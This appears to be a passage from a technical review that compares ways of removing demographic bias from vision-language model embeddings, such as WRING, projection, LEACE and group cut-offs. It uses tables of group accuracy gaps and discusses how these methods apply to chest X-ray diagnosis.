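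Their alternative, WRING, rotates the embedding instead of shortening it. It replaces the removed component with one of the same length that is equally similar to every group. Gerych and colleagues tested it on classifying hair color in celebrity photographs. The table shows differences in accuracy between groups, in percentage points, after correcting only for gender.

| Correction | Gender | Age | Skin tone |
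|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Projection | 11.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| WRING | 9.2 | 4.1 | 8.9 |

Projection widened the gaps for age and skin tone, which it did not target. WRING narrowed the gender gap more than projection did, but it also had these side effects, and its skin tone gap was larger than projection's. Directions based on words removed less bias than directions based on the average embeddings of labeled images. The more effective version therefore needs attribute labels, which using words was meant to avoid.

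Gerych and colleagues tested their projection on photographs of faces, dogs and clothing, not radiographs. *Toward Robust Medical Fairness* (2025) uses a similar projection in medical vision-language models, but as one step of a larger training method, so its separate effect is hard to judge. Word-based directions may work less well on X-rays, because radiology reports rarely mention a patient's sex and a model trained on them may link the word "male" only loosely to image features. Some link probably exists, since adding a patient's sex, age or race to the sentences given to CheXzero changed its diagnostic gaps.

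### Comparison with erasure

The corrections differ in what they aim to change and in the information they need.

| Correction | Needed for fitting | Attribute needed for new patients | Target | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Embeddings, attributes | No | Linear encoding of the attribute | Small average loss of AUROC on X-rays |
| Group cut-offs | Scores, diagnoses, attributes | Yes | A chosen error rate | AUROC unchanged; fewer errors of one kind, more of the other |
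| Group recalibration | Scores, diagnoses, attributes | Yes | Correct probabilities in each group | AUROC within groups unchanged |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Embeddings, diagnoses; attributes if tuned for fairness | No | Better diagnosis; gaps indirectly | Often higher |
| Pruning and bias gradient descent | Weights, images, diagnoses, attributes | No | A chosen gap in error rates | Balanced accuracy 0 to 0.03 lower on X-rays |
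| Word-based projection | Matching text encoder, phrases | No | Similarity to chosen words | Uncertain on X-rays |

If a hospital knows its patients' attributes and error rates differ between groups only because the groups share a cut-off, the most direct remedy is a separate cut-off for each group. If the model ranks patients in one group less accurately, the hospital needs a better classifier head, better images or better labels for that group.

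A hospital can also apply group cut-offs after erasure, for example to correct the increase in missed disease that Askari and Golnari found among patients over 80. For race, however, the aims of the two methods conflict, because a hospital that erases race so that diagnoses will not depend on it would then have to look up every patient's race to choose the cut-off.
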